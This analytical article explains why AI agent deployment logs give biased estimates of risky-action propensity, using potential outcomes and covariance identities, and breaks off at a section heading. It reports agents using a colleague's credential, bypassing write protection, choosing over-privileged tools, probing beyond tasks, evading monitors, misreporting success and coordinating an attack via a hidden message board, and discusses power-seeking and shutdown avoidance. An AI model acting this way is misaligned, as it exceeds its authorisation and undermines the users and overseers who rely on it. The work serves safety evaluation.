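# Why opportunities observed in AI agent deployment logs give biased estimates of risky-action propensity

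## What a deployment log shows and what propensity means

An AI agent is a software system that works through a task in steps, with a language model choosing each step. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a loop: the model plans an action, the surrounding software carries it out (runs a command, edits a file, calls an online service), and the result goes back to the model to inform its next choice. Some actions are risky. In 2025, a coding agent from Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task, one of the cases behind *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026). An agent's propensity for a risky action is how often it takes that action when it has the opportunity, regardless of intent.

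People who run agents would like to estimate propensity from the records they already keep. The obvious estimate is the number of times the agent took the action divided by the number of times it could have. This estimate can be badly wrong because an agent's earlier actions partly determine which opportunities it meets later. Statisticians call this error selection bias, which occurs when the observed cases differ systematically from the cases the question is about.

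*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment log as a step-by-step record of tool calls (the agent's requests to other programs), risk scores from monitoring software, and outcomes. It uses "deployer" for the organisation that runs an agent and holds its logs. A session is one run of an agent on one task, from its first instruction to its end. The public dataset *SWE-chat* holds 6,000 real coding sessions with 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 a session. Logs are attractive because they contain this much detail. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that a success score alone discards the actions and reasoning that led to the result.

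### A colleague's credential

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to send finished code to a shared repository and open a pull request, which is a formal proposal that others accept the code. The server rejects the agent's access token, the credential that shows whose account it is using. A nearby file contains a valid token belonging to the user's colleague. The task doesn't require that token, since the user can renew his own, but the agent could use it to finish immediately under the colleague's name.

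Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, built a test around this situation. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a second language model continue each one, writing the user's messages and the results of commands. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro found the colleague's account, reasoned that "switching accounts might be risky", switched anyway, opened the pull request and switched back. When the simulated user objected, the agent switched to the colleague's account again to close the pull request.

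A decision point is a step at which an agent chooses its next action, and the point's history, H, is everything that happened earlier in the session. An opportunity (O = 1) is a situation in which a specified risky action is available to the agent, and O = 0 marks a decision point without one. Uptake means taking the risky action when it is available.

The analyst still has to decide when the opportunity begins. If it begins when the file exists, searching for the file is part of the response to the opportunity. If it begins when the text of the credential reaches the agent, the search comes before the opportunity and only using the credential counts as uptake. The later starting point fits the word "open" better, since an agent cannot use a credential it has not read. It also means that an agent that searches for credentials creates some of its own opportunities. A self-created opportunity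 is one that exists because of something the agent did earlier, while a placed opportunity is one that an evaluator puts into the environment.

### Can do and would do

To use a stray credential, an agent must recognise the string as a credential and know how to switch accounts. That is capability, what an agent can do, whereas propensity concerns what it would do. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate the two. Every scenario gives a model a job and two tools, either of which would nominally finish it. One tool is safe and the other is harmful. The instructions name the harmful tool, forbid its use and describe the damage it would do. It needs no input values, so even a weak model can call it, and the scenarios supply everything a model needs to call the safe one.

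Then the experimenters make the safe tool fail. Each correct call to it returns an error, along with an assurance that the fault lies elsewhere in the system. Up to twelve messages follow, each applying more pressure than the last, for instance through a closer deadline or a greater threat of replacement. The run ends when the model calls the harmful tool or when the messages run out. The score is a proportion:

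PropensityScore = scenarios in which the model calls the harmful tool ÷ all scenarios

Under full pressure, the scores of twelve models ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no pressure, o3 scored 2.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.1%. The scores had almost no correlation (about 0.10) with a common rating of general ability. Newer models have since replaced these, but the design is still useful as a contrast with logs.

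The design puts the harmful tool on every model's list from the first step of every scenario. A model does not have to search for the tool and cannot avoid it by keeping to its task, so the denominator stays the same whatever the model does. However, the score counts a model that gives in even once in as many as 156 exchanges, so it measures whether a model ever gives in under mounting pressure rather than how often it does so per decision point.

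According to *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), the EU AI Code of Practice suggests that evaluators consider propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that propensities need a formal model separate from the standard one, which compares ability with difficulty.

### Three rates

In deployment, nobody fixes the denominator of the misuse rate. Suppose a deployer's log holds 1,000 sessions, each with one decision point at which the agent might see the colleague's credential. The agent saw it in 200 sessions and used it in 30 of those. Three different quantities could be described as "how often the agent misuses credentials".

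| Quantity | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Log rate | Risky actions divided by opportunities, both counted in the log | 30 / 200 = 15% |
| Random-placement rate | Share of opportunities the agent would take if they were placed without regard to its history | Unknown |
| Incident rate | Risky actions per session, whether or not an opportunity was present | 30 / 1,000 = 3% |

A deployer estimating harm wants the incident rate. Multiplying it by next month's sessions and the average loss per misuse gives an expected loss, as long as the agent and its work stay the same. (The term "incident rate" is slightly loose, because a risky action may cause no harm, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, reserve "incident" for events that do.) Most published figures from real use are incident rates. For example, *Measuring coding agent misalignment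 in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions and reports severe cases of monitor evasion in around 2% of them, and of misrepresented success in about as many.

The incident rate is a poor basis for comparing models because it depends on both how the agent responds to opportunities and how many it encounters. Lim and Neo found credential misuse in 1 to 6 of every 100 continued sessions, depending on the model. They also report that in some runs the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credential. A low rate may therefore mean that the agent declined to misuse the credential or that it never had the chance. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is safer than the old one needs to compare their random-placement rates, which are defined as if both models faced the same opportunities.

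The log rate also has a legitimate use. A deployer considering a human approval step each time a credential comes into view needs to know how many of those moments currently end in misuse, and 15% is the correct figure for that. The figure becomes misleading when someone applies it to moments the agent did not reach.

So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, show how far apart such numbers can lie. They studied assistants that serve several people from one shared memory, so that notes for one user can contain another user's password. Their analysis splits harm into a chain:

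P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(use | exposure) × P(account changes | use)

The vertical bar means "given". Exposure corresponds to the opportunity, and multiplying the first two factors gives an incident rate, as 20% × 15% = 3% does in the example above. In the study's main configuration, the memory returned somebody else's credential for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required. But when credentials were retrieved in the ordinary way, the model DeepSeek Flash used somebody else's credential in 0 of 60 runs under one wording of the notes and 3 of 60 under another. An auditor who counted only exposures would have judged nearly every such system unsafe. The study also avoids a problem with the coding agent example, where the agent reads the colleague's token because it opened a file. In the study, the memory system retrieves the notes before the agent takes its first step, so nothing the agent does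 during the run can affect whether the exposure occurs.

### What the agent would have done

The random-placement rate refers partly to occasions that never arose, which statisticians handle with potential outcomes. For a single decision point with a fixed history, Y(1) is 1 if the agent would use the credential when it is in view and 0 if it would not. Y(0) is what the agent would do with no credential in view. Both values are defined for the decision point, but only one of the two situations happens.

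For a risky action that needs an opportunity, Y(0) = 0, because the action is impossible without one. When So and colleagues checked the equivalent assumption in their setting, no agent acted in another person's account in 500 runs without the shared memory. The assumption depends on a complete definition of the opportunity. If the agent could also reach the colleague's account through a browser she had left logged in, Y(0) could be 1, and the definition of O would have to include the browser.

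Writing Y for what the agent actually did, the observed action is

Y = O × Y(1) + (1 − O) × Y(0) = O × Y(1)

A zero in the log is therefore ambiguous. Where O = 1, it means that the agent declined. Where O = 0, the agent had nothing to decline, and Y(1) could be either value. (Language models usually sample their outputs, so the same agent might act differently on a rerun from the same point. Y(1) can then stand for the result of one such run, and its average for a probability.)

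In the example, the log contains Y(1) for 200 decision points and lacks it for 800. If the agent would have used the credential at none of the 800, the random-placement rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. If it would have used it at all of them, the rate is 830 out of 1,000, or 83%. The log alone does not narrow that range, and the 15% estimate, though it looks precise, is only one value within it. Zhao and colleagues use worst-case bounds of this kind, taken from the econometrician Charles Manski, to work out what a log implies about an agent under changed rules. In their account, logs describe the current system and bear on a changed one only under assumptions that need support from outside the records. A deployment in which opportunities fell at random would be a changed system of this kind.

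### The assumption behind the log rate

In the new notation, the log rate is P(Y(1) = 1 | O = 1), the share of decision points with an opportunity at which the agent would take it. The random-placement rate is P(Y(1) = 1), the share of all decision points at which the agent would take an opportunity if it had one. Anyone who reads the log rate as a propensity assumes that the two rates are equal. They are equal if O is independent of Y(1), meaning that opportunities are equally common at the points where the agent would take them and the points where it would not. Because O and Y(1) each have only two values, equality also requires independence, as long as some decision points have an opportunity and some do not. Independence would hold if a coin toss decided where credentials appeared.

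The assumption is likely to fail for an agent that acts over many steps. A coding agent may make dozens of tool calls before it sees a credential, and the resulting history H can affect both O and Y(1). After a server rejects its token, an agent that opens configuration files is more likely to find a colleague's token than one that stops and reports the error. The cause of the search, perhaps an impatient user or a habit of treating every error as an obstacle to clear, may also make the agent more likely to use what it finds. Power-seeking, which means acquiring access, resources or options beyond what the task needs, would further strengthen the association between finding a credential and using it. The association can also be negative, as when a cautious agent inspects many files to check its work but uses none of the credentials it finds. In either case, O and Y(1) are associated, and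 the log rate differs from the random-placement rate by an amount that depends on the strength of that association.

Misalignment between developer and agent clusters in real sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions and finds that the probability of misalignment was 0.519 if the previous session in the same repository contained some, and 0.336 otherwise. The analysis does not count opportunities, so the clustering could come from difficult repositories as easily as from anything the agents carried forward. It is still a reason not to treat logged sessions as independent draws.

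### Propensity relative to what

Even an agent's random-placement rate depends on the situations in which it is measured. In a stress test by So and colleagues, the memory lacked the user's own credential for an app and presented another person's as the user's record. Each of seven agents used that credential in 28 to 33 of its 35 runs. When the researchers also included the user's own credential, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek Flash and from 31 to 0 for Claude Sonnet 5. Lim and Neo saw a similar dependence in a test with a write-protected file. Without an explicit rule, all three of their models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. With a written rule against it, two of the models stopped entirely and the third, Kimi K3, still did it in 13. It makes little sense to call any one of these figures an agent's true propensity, because each is relative to a set of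 situations, which has to be named. Sehwag and colleagues define every PropensityScore relative to a stated context and collection of scenarios.

For the coding agent, the set might be described as the moments in this deployer's ordinary sessions just after the server rejects the agent's token, weighted by how often they occur, with a colleague's working token then placed in view. A log rate also refers to a set of situations, but nobody chose that set, and the agent's own conduct helped determine it. Some histories may be missing entirely. If the agent never opens another file after the user tells it to leave credentials alone, the log contains no cases in which it had a token in front of it after that instruction. The statistical condition that rules out such gaps, called positivity, is that every kind of history must have some chance of containing an opportunity.

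## How an agent's earlier actions shape its later opportunities

When the server rejects the coding agent's token, the agent can tell the user or it can start opening configuration files. If it opens files, a colleague's token may come into view a few commands later, and only then does the agent face the choice of using it. The sequence runs:

early choice → changed environment → opportunity (O = 1) → uptake

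The environment includes the text the agent has already read, because that text can also affect its next choice. No step in the sequence is guaranteed. For example, the files may contain no token, or the agent may find one and leave it alone.

This sequence biases the log rate only if something in the history affects both O and Y(1). The search could affect both if an agent is more likely to use a token after ten failed commands than after one.

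An agent creates later opportunities mainly by gaining permissions or tools, exploring beyond its task, leaving files or memory behind, or earning enough trust that its operators grant it more access.

### Gaining permissions and tools

Many agents start with more access than they need. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes companies that run several agents on shared systems. Administrators there grant permissions by role and seldom revise them, while assignments change hourly, so every agent has far broader permissions than its current work requires. This excess access creates opportunities for risky actions whatever the agent does. The agent creates more when it chooses a broader tool than the task requires, such as an administrator's database connection when a read-only one would do. It can then delete a table at any later step of the session.

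Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how readily agents use tools with broad privileges when narrower ones could do the task. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios offers three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six can finish the task. The narrow tools return temporary errors unrelated to privileges, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns, and its behaviour counts as over-privileged if it uses a broad tool while an untried narrow one remains.

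Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open-weight model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made a large difference even for a careful model like GPT-5.2. It went straight to a broad tool in 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35. At each stage it had fewer scenarios left in which it could still switch, so these counts, if anything, understate the rise.

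Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated errors erode an agent's confidence in the narrow tools. If so, an agent tends to acquire broad access after a series of errors, and those errors might also affect how it uses that access. The type of privilege also mattered. Qwen3.5-397B chose over-privileged tools in 42.4% of the scenarios where the broad tools carried greater authority and 45.7% of those where they bypassed a safety check, but in only 13.1% of those where they reached more users or systems. Greater authority and disabled checks plausibly open the most further opportunities, but the study can't confirm this because its scenarios end after five turns and don't show what agents later do with broad access.

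An agent's choice of tool also depends on how the tools are labeled. In a follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), labels stating each tool's privilege level reduced premature use of broad tools in every model with a measurable rate of it, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. Two deployers could therefore run the same model, label their tools differently, and log different numbers of later opportunities for risky actions.

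### Exploring beyond the task

An agent can also meet more opportunities by looking at more things, with no change in its permissions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) analysed 6,864 agent runs and found that agents exceeded what the user had authorised in 19.2% of them. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high-effort setting, often kept exploring instead of finishing. It reached the 35-step limit in 22% of its runs, and in 43% of those that used the agent software OpenHands, mostly without completing the task. A 35-step run gives an agent many more chances to come across a credential than a ten-step run. Overall, however, low-effort and high-effort runs of the same model on the same task did not differ significantly in how often the agent exceeded its authorisation.

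In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, the epidemiologists Jiang and Colditz (2026) tested the link between exploring and later misconduct more directly. They followed 200 agents built on nine models, much as medical researchers follow smokers and non-smokers. Every agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks. The instructions named the files each task needed and said the other files in the folder were not part of it, but did not forbid opening them. The researchers counted opening one of these other files as curiosity. They defined probing as going beyond the assignment, for instance by opening something outside the folder, inspecting the machine's settings or attempting an action that the environment blocked.

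Agents showed curiosity in 834 of the 3,600 tasks and probing in 641. The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high when the agent had already shown curiosity in the same task as when it hadn't, after adjusting for the model, the task and the number of commands so far. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an agent without earlier curiosity had a 10% chance of probing, multiplying its odds by 1.96 would raise that chance to about 18%.) The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.08 to 3.55, so the data are compatible with almost no difference in odds or a more than threefold one.

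All the agents had the same tasks, files, tools and instructions, in the same order, so no agent probed more because it had a messier folder or a harder problem. Deployment logs contain many differences in assignments like these, and a messy folder could lead to both more exploring and more misconduct without either causing the other. Jiang and Colditz describe the shared tasks as a way to standardise the opportunities for behaviour.

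That description is exact only for the first command of the first task, because the agents' histories diverge afterward. An agent that has opened an unneeded file may have read the name of a directory elsewhere on the machine that another agent on the same task has never seen. Only an agent that has already left the folder can use private information from outside it, which is one form of probing. Each agent also kept a notebook from one task to the next, so by the ninth task two agents with identical files could be working from different notes. Adjusting for the number of commands accounts for how long an agent has worked, but not for what it has read.

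We therefore can't tell from the cohort whether curiosity led agents to opportunities or whether some agents were both more curious and more inclined to probe. Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity would prevent about 25% of probing events (95% confidence interval 5% to 38%) if the association is causal, but they acknowledge that unmeasured differences could explain it. Their results also give some reason to doubt that the association is causal, because curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the last twelve, while probing stayed between 17% and 19% throughout. If curiosity were a major cause, probing should have fallen too, although the estimated trend is too imprecise to rule out a small decline.

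### Persistent files and earned trust

The notebook in that study is a small example of the third channel. Suppose the coding agent copies the colleague's token into a notes file to save time later. The next session starts by opening that file, so the token is available before the agent has done anything else. An analyst who counts an opportunity as self-created only when the same session produced it would attribute this one to the environment. The shared memory that So and colleagues studied raises the same problem between users, because notes from one person's session can supply the opportunity in another's. Tracing such an opportunity to its origin requires logs that link sessions and record who wrote each file.

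The fourth channel is the operator, who may stop approving each command after watching an agent work for a month without trouble. *AuthorityLens* (2026) reports that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Full Access mode allows essentially the same outcomes as the modes that require approval, but raises the share of those outcomes that the agent can bring about alone from 53% to 100%. If an opportunity means a risky action that the agent can take without anyone's consent, switching to Full Access creates opportunities at many decision points where none existed before.

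*AuthorityLens* measures what each mode permits, but not why operators choose it. If operators choose a mode that lets the agent act without review because its log looks clean, they may grant that mode to an agent that has never encountered a stray credential. Nobody would then be checking when the agent gets its first opportunities. Operators may also withdraw access after an incident, which takes opportunities away from the agents most prone to risky actions and pushes the association between O and Y(1) in the negative direction.

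### How caution removes opportunities

A cautious choice early in a session can remove all later opportunities for risky action. If the coding agent reports the rejected token, the user renews it, the agent never searches the configuration files, and the session ends without it finding a stray credential. An agent that picks the read-only database connection can't delete a table later, even if it is inclined to. Some cautious actions also affect later sessions. If the agent comes across the colleague's token and reports it, the colleague can cancel it, which prevents its use even by later agents that would have used it.

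An agent whose earlier caution prevents most opportunities for risky action contributes few cases to the log. Those few are unusual because they arose despite its caution, as when a server prints a token in an error message. The agent might handle these cases better than the ones it avoided, because the source is obviously a mistake, or it might handle them worse, because they are unexpected. The log contains no information about the avoided cases, so we can't use it to determine which is true. A low count of opportunities is also weak evidence of caution, since an agent given short, simple tasks would have a low count too.

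### Why power-seeking brings more opportunities

A power-seeking agent gains access to more actions, and some of the extra ones will usually be risky, so it will tend to meet more opportunities for risky action than an agent that acquires only what it needs. Whether to expect agents to seek power is much debated, and the best-known formal result is a theorem from 2019.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work with Markov decision processes. These are mathematical models in which an agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy obtains the most reward possible. The paper defines the power of a state s as the reward an optimal agent could go on to obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

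POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V* is the greatest total reward obtainable from s on, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front rescales the total to the size of a single reward. If rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

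The theorem concerns which actions are optimal for most reward functions. A small example shows the idea behind the proof. An agent can go left, to a single end state, or right, to a junction that leads to two end states. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three end states. An agent that cares only about where it ends up will head for the 3, which is on the right in four of the six cases. Swapping the left reward with one on the right turns any assignment where going left is optimal into one where going right is optimal, so going left can't be optimal in a majority of cases.

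Turner and colleagues generalise this swapping argument. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown is usually a single end state, so for most reward functions, the policies that maximise long-run average reward avoid it. In the running example, stopping to report the error is a bit like going left, while getting a working token keeps several ways of finishing the task available. The comparison is loose because nobody has shown that a coding session has the required symmetry.

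The result requires a finite Markov decision process whose state the agent can observe, the symmetry, and an optimal policy. The claim about larger sets of end states also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over the long run. "Most" gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although, as the paper acknowledges, developers don't pick rewards at random. Without the symmetry, the conclusion can fail. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second is optimal for twice as many reward functions.

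Critics object that the theorem concerns optimal policies, whereas real agents run on trained models. A language model is not an optimal policy for any reward function its developers wrote, and training with rewards can shape a model's habits without making it pursue reward. Turner and colleagues concede that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, but they reply that the field aims to bring learned policies closer to optimality and that they expect the main conclusions to carry over.

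Later work tries to prove that expectation. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal and requires only that changing some parameter, such as the goal, can redirect the agent's choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. A rule that picks the same outcome whatever the parameter does not meet this condition. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training gives an agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received. They prove that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. This result answers the critics only if trained models have goals of this kind, which is a large part of what the critics doubt.

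Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power is useful for most goals, agents may not pursue it, because an agent can have several goals at once and may refuse to sacrifice the others. He notes that money would help with many of his own aims, but he still wouldn't rob a bank. He mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will seek power to a catastrophic degree. Log rates can be biased by much less than that, since a single unnecessary administrator's tool can change which opportunities an agent meets. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes a limit that is more relevant to ordinary deployments. In many situations no option clearly gives more power than the others, and the theory then makes no prediction. Choosing between two configuration files to open is probably such a situation.

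Measured rates of outright power-seeking are low so far. In *SysAdmin* (2026), a language-model judge flagged it in 1.82% of runs, and human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51 flags. The judge also flagged all 40 control runs in which the researchers had told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek extra privileges, so it can detect at least blatant cases. Over-privileged tool choice was far more common in most of the models Yang and colleagues tested. The two studies define their targets differently, so their rates aren't strictly comparable, but shortcuts after an error seem to be a more frequent source of self-created opportunities than any general drive for power.

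### Clustered actions and opportunities from other agents

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity exercises had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. These actions occurred in 10 runs, compared with about 18 expected if they had been distributed at random. One agent took most of them in a single sustained line of activity. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. It had allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters for the test, so the numbers don't apply to public use.

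Feedback could explain why a run with one unsanctioned action is more likely to contain another. The first action gives the agent new accounts, files or contacts, and these make the next one possible. Stable differences between runs could also explain it. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the runs. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, which could have raised its tendency to break them throughout the run. Counting unsanctioned actions per run can't separate the two explanations, but an evaluator could do better by restarting a run from the same point with the products of the earlier action removed.

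Jiang and Colditz's cohort shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Only 72 of the 200 agents ever probed, and those 72 did so in about nine of their 18 tasks on average. If every agent had probed in each task with an independent probability of 18%, the overall rate, about 97% of agents would have probed at least once. A few models with a strong tendency to probe could explain this clustering, and so could agents reading in their notebooks where they had looked before.

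AISI's agents also affected one another. One of them left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing what it had left behind, which later agents found and used. This violates the assumption behind the previous section's potential outcomes that an agent's opportunities and responses don't depend on what other agents do. Statisticians call such a violation interference. *Permitted but Unauthorized* describes a common setting for it, in which one agent has technical permission to act on resources assigned to another.

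Interference was much more extensive in an incident at OpenAI earlier the same month. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for the evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated, on a cybersecurity benchmark. Roughly 1,200 of them communicated over an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A few agents found the opening and posted it on the board. This gave hundreds of others an opportunity that their own earlier work had not produced, except by leading them to the board.

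Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Those that joined were at most a few per cent of all the agents launched. The first figure resembles a log rate and the second an incident rate. Neither is a random-placement rate, because the agents that found the board were usually ones with impossible tasks that had already begun looking for ways to cheat. Nobody knows how many of the other agents would have joined if they had found it.

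The board also changed how agents responded. Some agents gave others assignments or pressed them to take part, and Wijk and colleagues note that the recipients may have treated these messages as instructions. (The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that errors probably remain.) An agent's Y(1) may therefore depend on whether it sees the opportunity alone or when hundreds of others are already taking part. Anyone estimating uptake from this incident has to specify which of those situations the estimate describes, and can't treat 533 agents reading the same messages as independent observations.

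## How the selection distorts the rate for a single agent

Simple algebra gives the exact difference between the log rate and the random-placement rate. The log rate is too high when opportunities occur mostly at the decision points where the agent is most likely to act, and too low when they occur mostly where it is least likely to act.

### The covariance identity

Let E stand for an average over all the decision points under study, with or without an opportunity. Y(1) is always 0 or 1, so its average is the share of points at which the agent would act, and E[Y(1)] is the random-placement rate. The log rate is the same average over only the points that have an opportunity. Multiplying Y(1) by O turns every other point into a zero, which gives

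E[Y(1) | O = 1] = E[O × Y(1)] / P(O = 1)

The numerator is the incident rate, since O × Y(1) is the observed action Y. Now subtract the random-placement rate from both sides and put the right-hand side over one denominator:

E[Y(1) | O = 1] − E[Y(1)] = (E[O × Y(1)] − P(O = 1) × E[Y(1)]) / P(O = 1)

Because O is also 0 or 1, P(O = 1) equals E[O]. The expression in brackets is therefore the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of covariance:

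E[Y(1) | O = 1] − E[Y(1)] = Cov(Y(1), O) / P(O = 1)

The covariance is positive if opportunities are more common at the decision points where the agent would take them, and negative if they are more common where it would decline. If they are equally common at both, the covariance is zero and the log rate is correct. This includes the case where every decision point has an opportunity, since the log then omits none of them.

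A deployer can estimate P(O = 1) by counting decision points and opportunities, but cannot estimate the covariance, because it depends on Y(1) at the points without an opportunity, where Y(1) is not observed.

Survey statisticians use the same formula to describe who answers a poll. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives it for a population in which each person has a value of interest, such as a voting intention, and an indicator R that equals 1 if the data include that person. He calls it a trivial variation on an identity from Hartley and Ross (1954). For an agent, decision points replace people, Y(1) replaces the voting intention and O replaces R. Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022), in *Six Statistical Senses*, link the two settings by treating potential outcomes as a kind of missing data.

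Meng stresses that the identity is exact and needs no assumption about probability, because the right-hand side only rearranges the left. It holds for one finished log as well as for an average over many. However, it requires the recorded values to be correct. If monitoring software records a harmless command as the use of a credential, that adds an error beyond the one the identity describes.

### A thousand sessions

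The possible size of the gap can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 sessions with one decision point each. In 100 of them, it widened its access before reaching that point, for instance by choosing an administrator's tool that the task did not need. Assume that within these 100 sessions, and within the other 900, whether an opportunity appears is unrelated to whether the agent would take it.

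| | Access widened | Access not widened | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Chance of an opportunity | 50% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Expected opportunities | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| Uptake when there is an opportunity | 20% | 1% | 15.0% (log rate) |
| Expected risky actions | 10 | 0.18 | 10.18 |

The log rate is 10.18 / 68 = 15.0%. If opportunities fell at random, each group would count in proportion to its sessions, and the agent would take 10% × 20% + 90% × 1% = 2.9% of them. Treating the log rate as a propensity therefore overstates it about fivefold. The incident rate is 10.18 / 1,000 = 1.0%. These are expected values, and a real log would vary around them.

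The identity gives the same gap of 12.1 percentage points (15.0% minus 2.9%). The covariance is E[O × Y(1)] − P(O = 1) × E[Y(1)] = 0.01018 − (0.068 × 0.029) = 0.008208, and dividing it by P(O = 1) = 0.068 gives 0.121.

The agent behaves the same way in both calculations, and only the weights differ. Sessions with widened access are 10% of the total but supply 50 of the 68 opportunities, so their 20% uptake has a weight of 74% in the log rate. An analyst who could tell the groups apart might reweight them, but 18 opportunities, with an expected 0.18 risky actions, are very little data for estimating a 1% uptake.

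With two groups, the covariance also has a simple form:

Cov(Y(1), O) = share in one group × share in the other × difference in opportunity × difference in uptake

In this example, the product is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.48 × 0.19 = 0.008208. It is zero if either difference is zero, so a case against the log rate needs evidence both that agents create their own opportunities and that uptake varies with the same histories. Most of the studies of over-privileged tools and unnecessary exploration did not measure whether uptake varies in this way.

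Swapping the two uptake figures reverses the error. In this hypothetical case, the agent opens many files to check its work in 100 sessions, sees a stray credential in half of them, and uses 1% of those it sees. In the other 900 sessions it hurries, sees a credential only 2% of the time, and uses 20% of those. The expected log still has 68 opportunities, but only 0.5 + 3.6 = 4.1 risky actions, for a log rate of 6.0%. The random-placement rate is 18.1%. The gap is again 12.1 points, but the log rate is now too low, at a third of the random-placement rate, so a fairly reckless agent looks much more careful than it is.

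Both logs contain 68 opportunities, and neither rate looks implausible. A deployer who saw only the totals could not tell whether to correct each rate up or down.

### Why more sessions do not help

Meng rewrites the gap as a product of three terms:

gap = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

In an agent's log, ρ is the correlation between O and Y(1), and f is the share of decision points with an opportunity. σ is the standard deviation of Y(1), which measures how much the agent's readiness varies between points. In the example, ρ = 0.194, f = 0.068 and σ = 0.168, and the product is again 0.121.

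The log rate can be just as distorted when the correlation is well below 0.19. If opportunities were ten times rarer in both groups, with chances of 5% and 0.2%, the widened sessions would still supply 74% of the opportunities and the log rate would still be 15.0%, but the correlation would fall to about 0.06. Anyone who judged the selection by its correlation would wrongly conclude that most of it had gone.

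Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Surveys had collected voting intentions from about 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters. He estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a survey and intending to vote for Donald Trump. That was enough to make the raw average no more accurate than a random sample of about 400 people.

Craiu and colleagues give an approximate formula for the size of the random sample that would have the same average squared error: f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ². For the 1,000 sessions, this size is about two, so the 68 logged opportunities are roughly as informative about the random-placement rate as two opportunities placed at random. They are still good evidence about the opportunities the agent did meet.

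Collecting more sessions does not close the gap between the log rate and the random-placement rate of 2.9%. With 68 opportunities, a conventional 95% confidence interval around the log rate runs from about 6% to 23%, which already excludes 2.9%. With 100,000 sessions and 6,800 opportunities, it runs from 14.1% to 15.8%. Meng describes this problem as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The interval accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for selection, so more data narrows it around the wrong rate.

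Measuring the gap once, with a careful experiment, and subtracting it from every later log is unreliable because the gap can change. *Big data, big problems* (2021) illustrates this with a simplified online survey about vaccination. The population has two groups, one of which is a quarter as likely to respond as the other, and group membership also affects whether a person gets vaccinated. As vaccination spreads, the correlation between responding and being vaccinated can grow, even though nobody's chance of responding has changed.

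The same thing can happen to an agent after an update. Suppose new training cuts uptake from 20% to 10% in the sessions with widened access and changes nothing else. The log rate becomes 5.18 / 68 = 7.6%, and the random-placement rate becomes 1.9%. Subtracting the old gap of 12.1 points from the log rate gives a negative propensity. Dividing by the old ratio of about 5.2 gives 1.5%, which is closer but still too low, even though the agent finds its opportunities as before.

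### Sessions that end after a risky action

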